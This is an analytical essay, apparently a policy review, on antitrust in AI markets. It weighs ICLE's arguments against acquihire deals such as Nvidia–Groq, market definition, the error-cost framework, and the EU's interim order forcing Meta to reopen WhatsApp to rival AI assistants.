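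Hannah Pittock gives perhaps the best reply. Competition law usually treats hiring as buying an input, like renting an office, because a company that loses an engineer can still compete. Pittock argues that a small research team can be almost all of a leading AI startup. If a rival hires that team, the startup stops making independent decisions about what to build, and it does not recover if some of the team's members later leave the rival. In the Inflection deal, the startup and its shareholders also waived legal claims over the hiring, so the deal involved more than job offers.

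Pittock's argument depends on computing power and data being fairly easy to buy, so that the team is what makes the startup a competitor. The FTC's evidence of shortages makes that doubtful. Some teams may have joined a platform because their startup could no longer afford to compete, in which case the deal removed a rival that was already failing. Her argument is most convincing for a startup that has a strong team and the resources to keep competing.

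Groq, a maker of AI chips, seems to have been such a startup. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired senior staff from the company in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion, nearly three times Groq's valuation a few months earlier. Alexandros Kazimirov, a critic of these deals, notes that Groq expected $500 million in revenue, reportedly had no plans to sell, and offered an alternative to Nvidia's processors for running AI models. He sees signs that Nvidia wanted to remove a competitor, but accepts that Groq's engineers could help Nvidia make better products. News of a Justice Department inquiry followed in September 2026.

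Nvidia and Groq were direct rivals, so ICLE's assurance that the platforms are buying into markets where they do not yet compete does not apply to their deal. The CMA's reason for clearing the Inflection deal does not apply either, because Groq was more than a marginal competitor. The Nvidia–Groq deal is therefore much harder for ICLE to defend than the three deals it defended in 2024.

Legal scholars are also looking for ways to bring these deals under the notification rules. In *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* (2026), Nina Fridman argues that the deals are purchases of a company's assets, including intangible ones, and that the authorities can already require firms to notify them of such purchases. If she is right, the authorities could review a deal before the team moves.

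Economists have shown how hiring deals could do harm, but not how often they do. In the model from *Startup Acquisitions* (2023), a firm may acquire a startup's staff mainly to keep them from a competitor, even if it uses them poorly. Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke show in *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power* (2024) that a firm might also acquire a startup's staff to remove the main rival bidder for specialized workers and so hold down their pay.

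There is less evidence from real markets. Another Truth on the Market post, *Gotta Catch ’Em All*, examines a recent paper by Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian on talent hoarding by large firms. In the paper's data, some software firms kept more skilled employees after the US Supreme Court weakened their patent protection. According to the post, the paper's claims about idle researchers and lost innovation come from its assumptions, and ordinary good management could explain the same pattern.

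### Anthropic as a test

ICLE predicted that platform money could help startups challenge OpenAI. Anthropic, whose models rank among the best, has clearly done so with backing from Amazon and Google, which also sell models of their own. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing described in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026). Amazon and Google did not stop it from becoming a major competitor, though its success doesn't show whether it would have grown as fast with other investors.

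The same filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic also had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. It must therefore keep growing quickly to pay for its commitments, and its suppliers have a lot of control over its costs.

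Anthropic has reduced its dependence on any one platform by buying from several. In November 2025 it agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, which planned to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. But the three largest cloud companies are now all its suppliers, investors and competitors. If one of them raised its prices, Anthropic could move some work to the others, though not quickly. OpenAI still seemed to be moving its systems to Azure 17 months after it partnered with Microsoft. Anthropic is a strong rival to the platforms but still depends heavily on them. A smaller startup with a single cloud partner would also be dependent, and would lack Anthropic's bargaining power.

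## Market definition and the case against early enforcement

ICLE's third argument is that the authorities know too little about AI markets to intervene safely. ICLE says officials cannot yet tell which products compete with each other, and that wrongly stopping a deal usually does more lasting damage than wrongly allowing one. Its advice on market definition is mostly sound, though ICLE does not always follow it. Its claim about which mistakes do more damage depends on estimates that it does not supply for AI.

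### Why "AI" is not one market

In their filing to the US Justice Department, Manne and colleagues argue that "AI" is far too broad a category to be a single market. The bottom layer is chips, whose makers also sell to video gamers and cryptocurrency miners. The layers above are training data, learning methods and applications, from chatbots to self-driving cars. A firm can be strong at one layer and weak at another.

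Manne and colleagues point out that language models compete with human translators, writers and customer-service staff, and that AI systems for analyzing data compete with older statistical methods. They suggest that enforcers first ask who the customers are and what they are buying, and whether AI changes the product enough to create a separate market. They say a somewhat better spell-checker probably competes with older ones, but a model that writes like a person might not.

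AI translation illustrates these questions. A tourist who points a phone at a menu would never have hired a translator, so AI offers that customer something new. A law firm that needs a contract translated could hire a person, so AI and human translators may belong in the same market. A software company that wants to translate live chat messages is buying a component for its own product, and human translators could not work fast enough. The same technology is therefore sold in at least two markets and possibly three.

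But people can compete with AI, as ICLE says, without keeping its price down. Suppose an AI service translates a contract for $10 and a human translator charges $300. The service could take most of the translators' work, yet very few customers would go back to them if it doubled its price.

### How the definition changes the result

Authorities often use the hypothetical monopolist test to define markets. They ask whether a company that controlled every product in a proposed market could profitably raise prices, typically by 5% for a year. If too many customers would leave, they add the products those customers would switch to and repeat the test. *ICLE Comments Re: Proposed Merger Enforcement Guidelines* (Adams, Fruits and colleagues, 2026) describes market definition as a tool for judging competition, not an end in itself. ICLE sent these comments to Canada's Competition Bureau in February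 2026 and reprinted them in its March *Spotlight* (2026).

Suppose each $10 translation costs $4 to provide. A 5% price increase raises the profit on each from $6 to $6.50, so the imaginary monopolist gains unless it loses more than about 7.7% of its sales. AI translation is therefore a market of its own if 3% of customers would switch to human translators, but if 15% would switch, the market includes human translators too.

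Suppose two AI companies want to merge. Customers spend $100 million a year on AI translation, $60 million of it with one company and $20 million with the other. They spend another $300 million on thousands of human translators. The merged company would have 80% of AI translation but only 20% of all translation. Canadian law presumes that a merger is harmful if it raises concentration by a set amount and either gives the firms more than 30% of a market or leaves the market highly concentrated. This merger would meet that test under the narrow definition but not the broad one. The narrow definition exaggerates the company's power if customers readily use human translators, and the broad one understates it if they don't.

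Many economists think the US Supreme Court defined a market too broadly in 1956, when it cleared DuPont of monopolizing cellophane. DuPont made about three-quarters of the cellophane sold in the country, but cellophane was less than a fifth of all flexible wrapping material, which the Court treated as the market. Customers may have been ready to switch to other wrapping only because DuPont had already raised its price as far as it could. Adams and colleagues include this "Cellophane fallacy" among the limits of the hypothetical monopolist test. If an AI monopolist raised its price until human translators looked attractive, a court could make the same mistake by counting those translators as competitors.

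Manne and colleagues accepted in 2024 that a market could be defined too broadly or too narrowly, but they thought overenforcement was the bigger threat, and their examples were of markets defined too narrowly. They also went against their own advice when they said that platforms and AI startups are not direct competitors, because nobody can know that without first working out which products compete.

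An authority can still act when market boundaries are unclear, because the uncertainty makes market shares less reliable but doesn't make a merger any safer. Manne and colleagues say that their advice "does not imply regulatory paralysis" and that officials may sometimes need to study the effects on competition directly. In the translation merger, officials could check how often customers had used an offer from one of the two AI companies to get a better deal from the other.

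ICLE distrusts market shares as evidence of harm but accepts them as grounds for leaving firms alone. Adams and colleagues want Canada to intervene only in exceptional cases when merging firms have less than 30% of a market. In another 2026 filing, ICLE asked the American authorities for safe harbors based on market share, set at 20% for collaborations between competitors and 25% for joint research. This is partly reasonable, because a small share is better evidence that a firm lacks market power than a large share is that a firm has it. But whether a firm falls below any such threshold depends on how the market is defined. Under the broad definition, the company with 80% of AI translation would fall below ICLE's 30% threshold.

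### The error-cost framework

An antitrust authority can err by stopping harmless conduct or by allowing harmful conduct. Under the error-cost framework, the best rule is the one that minimizes the combined harm from both mistakes. Frank Easterbrook, a law professor who soon became a federal judge, applied this framework to antitrust in his 1984 article *The Limits of Antitrust*. He argued that courts should worry more about condemning harmless conduct, because other firms then have to give up the same practice and the precedent may last for decades. If a court wrongly tolerates a monopoly, he reasoned, the monopoly's high prices should attract competitors.

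Adams and colleagues apply this reasoning to mergers, saying that wrongly blocking deals leads to lost efficiencies, fewer deals and less investment, while the harm from wrongly allowing one is "more often temporary". They want the most restraint in fast-changing markets. Manne and colleagues, citing the law professor Jonathan Barnett, had made a similar argument about AI. They said that officials are especially unsure what a business practice will do when a market is young, so they are more likely to stop a harmless one. But officials are also more likely to miss a harmful one, so uncertainty alone doesn't favor either enforcement or restraint.

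A hypothetical example shows how the net benefit of reviewing deals can depend on how much harm the bad ones would do. Suppose an authority reviews 100 deals, of which 5 are harmful. It stops 4 of the harmful deals, but also 30% of the 95 benign ones, or 28.5 on average. If each benign deal is worth 20 units to society, stopping them loses 570. If each harmful deal would do 200 units of harm, the review prevents 800 and has a net benefit of 230. If each would do only 100, the review prevents 400 and has a net loss of 170.

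The result can depend on how quickly new competitors enter. A harmful deal that costs society 50 a year would cost 100 in total if they ended the harm after two years, and 200 if they took four. The result also depends on the authority's accuracy. If it stopped only 10% of the benign deals, the loss would be just 190, and the review would be worthwhile even at the lower estimate of harm.

The framework favors restraint only if the estimates put into it do. Adams and colleagues cite a lot of research showing that concentration predicts harm poorly, but when they set out the framework, they offer no measurements of how long either kind of mistake lasts. In AI, that probably varies by layer. New chatbots have arrived quickly, so mistakes there may correct themselves. Chip plants take years to build, so ICLE's assumption that mistakes correct themselves is much weaker for chips.

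### When a dominant firm buys the new entrant

Entry is least likely to correct a mistake when a dominant firm buys a promising startup, because the startup may be the company that would have challenged it. Other challengers may emerge, but the dominant firm can try to buy them too.

The dominant firm can often outbid everyone else. Suppose it would earn 100 if it owned a startup's technology but only 60 if a smaller rival did. It would then pay up to 40 to keep the technology from the rival. If the technology would add only 20 to the rival's profit, the dominant firm can outbid it, even if it never uses the technology. In 2017 the drug company Mallinckrodt agreed to pay $100 million to settle FTC charges that a company it now owned had protected a monopoly by buying the U.S. rights to a competing drug. The settlement also required Mallinckrodt to license that drug to a competitor.

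Manne and colleagues reply that the chance to sell a startup encourages people to found and fund new ones. That is true as long as several buyers compete. A startup with only one serious buyer has to accept a lower price, so its founders and investors have less reason to take the risk.

This objection to the error-cost argument applies only when the buyer is dominant and the startup could threaten its position or help its rivals do so. It therefore fits Nvidia's deal with Groq much better than Amazon's investment in Anthropic. Officials also have very little evidence about what any young company will become. The objection supports examining purchases by dominant firms more closely, but not blocking them all.

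### Remedies that backfire

Manne and colleagues warn that an authority can make things worse even when it has found a real problem. Their main example is an order requiring a leading firm to share its data. They rely on Hagiu and Wright's model, in which data sharing helps consumers when one firm is far ahead, because the weaker firm becomes more competitive, but can hurt them when the firms are closely matched.

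Firms in the model offer customers good terms partly to get their data, which helps them improve their products and stay ahead later. If a firm has to give that data to its rival, winning a customer is worth less, so the firm has less reason to offer a discount. In the model, privacy rules that slow learning for everyone also unintentionally hurt the newcomer more than its rival, because the newcomer has more left to learn.

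This is a useful warning, but not a general argument against data sharing. An authority would be most likely to order sharing when one firm was far ahead, which is when, in the model, consumers gain. But it is hard to know how far ahead the leader is. Since the best AI models now lose their lead within months, forced sharing among their developers could easily do the harm that ICLE describes. A firm with a lasting lead in data for one task would be a better candidate for forced sharing.

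### The WhatsApp order

In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to give rival AI assistants free access to WhatsApp while it was still investigating whether Meta had broken the law. Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through an interface that AI companies had used to offer chatbots inside the app. On 15 October 2025 Meta banned general-purpose assistants from the interface, leaving only its own, Meta AI. According to GDN Online, the complaints about the ban came from small companies: the developer of the assistant Poke.com, the French startup Agentik and a Spanish rival.

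Italy's competition authority acted first, ordering Meta in December 2025 to suspend the ban (*A576*, 2025). When it opened the case that July, it feared that users would become "locked in" to Meta AI as the service used what it learned about them to improve its answers. ICLE's filings largely do not address this kind of learning about individual users.

Meta let rivals back onto WhatsApp on 4 March 2026 but charged them a fee. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) says that the fee appeared to have the same effect as the ban. The Commission can issue interim orders if it finds an apparent violation and an urgent risk of "serious and irreparable harm" to competition. It had done so only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. ICLE treats fast change as a reason to wait, but Teresa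 Ribera, the commissioner in charge, said that competition in fast-moving markets can disappear long before a final decision.

ICLE's point about market definition has less force here than in most AI cases, because the Commission provisionally found Meta dominant in messaging apps, an older and better understood market. The Commission still had to identify the market that Meta might harm, and chose general-purpose AI assistants. According to PPC Land's *EU pushes Meta toward interim measures over WhatsApp AI lockout*, these are distinct from bots built for specific tasks. ICLE's two questions lead to much the same market definition, because users of these assistants want help with almost anything, which a store's order-tracking bot cannot provide.

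It is less clear how much rivals need WhatsApp. Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures* quotes Meta denying that the interface is a key way for chatbots to reach people. The Commission rejected that argument, along with Meta's claims about technical strain and the fee, in its full decision published in October, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. But *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, treats whether access is indispensable as an open question. ChatGPT became the most popular chatbot through its own website and app, but a small, unknown company may depend more on an app that people already use.

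Meta also complained that the order gives OpenAI and other huge companies free use of a product that European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). This objection to the remedy is fair, since a lower fee might have kept small rivals in the market without subsidizing large ones. Ribera said that competitors could not afford Meta's fee, but gave no details.

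If the Commission is wrong to intervene, Meta loses fees and carries its rivals' traffic until the case ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. If the Commission had wrongly waited, small rivals might have left the market for good. In this case, wrongly waiting could have done more lasting harm than wrongly intervening, which is the opposite of what ICLE assumes.

Some of the order's drawbacks could still outlast it. Because the Commission objected to Meta closing an interface it had previously opened to others, other companies may conclude that it is safer never to open theirs. AI also changes so quickly that an order that made sense in 2026 could be out of date well before its three years are up.

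Calling the Commission's action "premature" is therefore only partly fair. The Commission acted before it had proved its case, but almost eight months after Meta had shut its rivals out. It was responding to conduct that had already occurred, whereas ICLE thought in 2024 that authorities were responding to theoretical dangers. The weaker part of the Commission's case is its prediction that the damage would be irreparable.

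The White House was less worried about competition in AI. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that Ryan Baasch, a senior White House economic official, said in March 2026 that concentration did not seem to be a problem and that at least five leading labs kept overtaking one another. But he was describing the companies that build models, and the WhatsApp case is about how their products reach customers. Even when labs compete strongly, the owner of a popular app can still shut some of them out.

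Meta has challenged the order in court, as Ferrari and Hirst (2026) reported in *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*. Such a challenge has succeeded before. In 2001 the Commission issued an interim order against IMS Health, a supplier of data on drug sales. Steptoe notes that a court suspended that order and the Commission later withdrew it.
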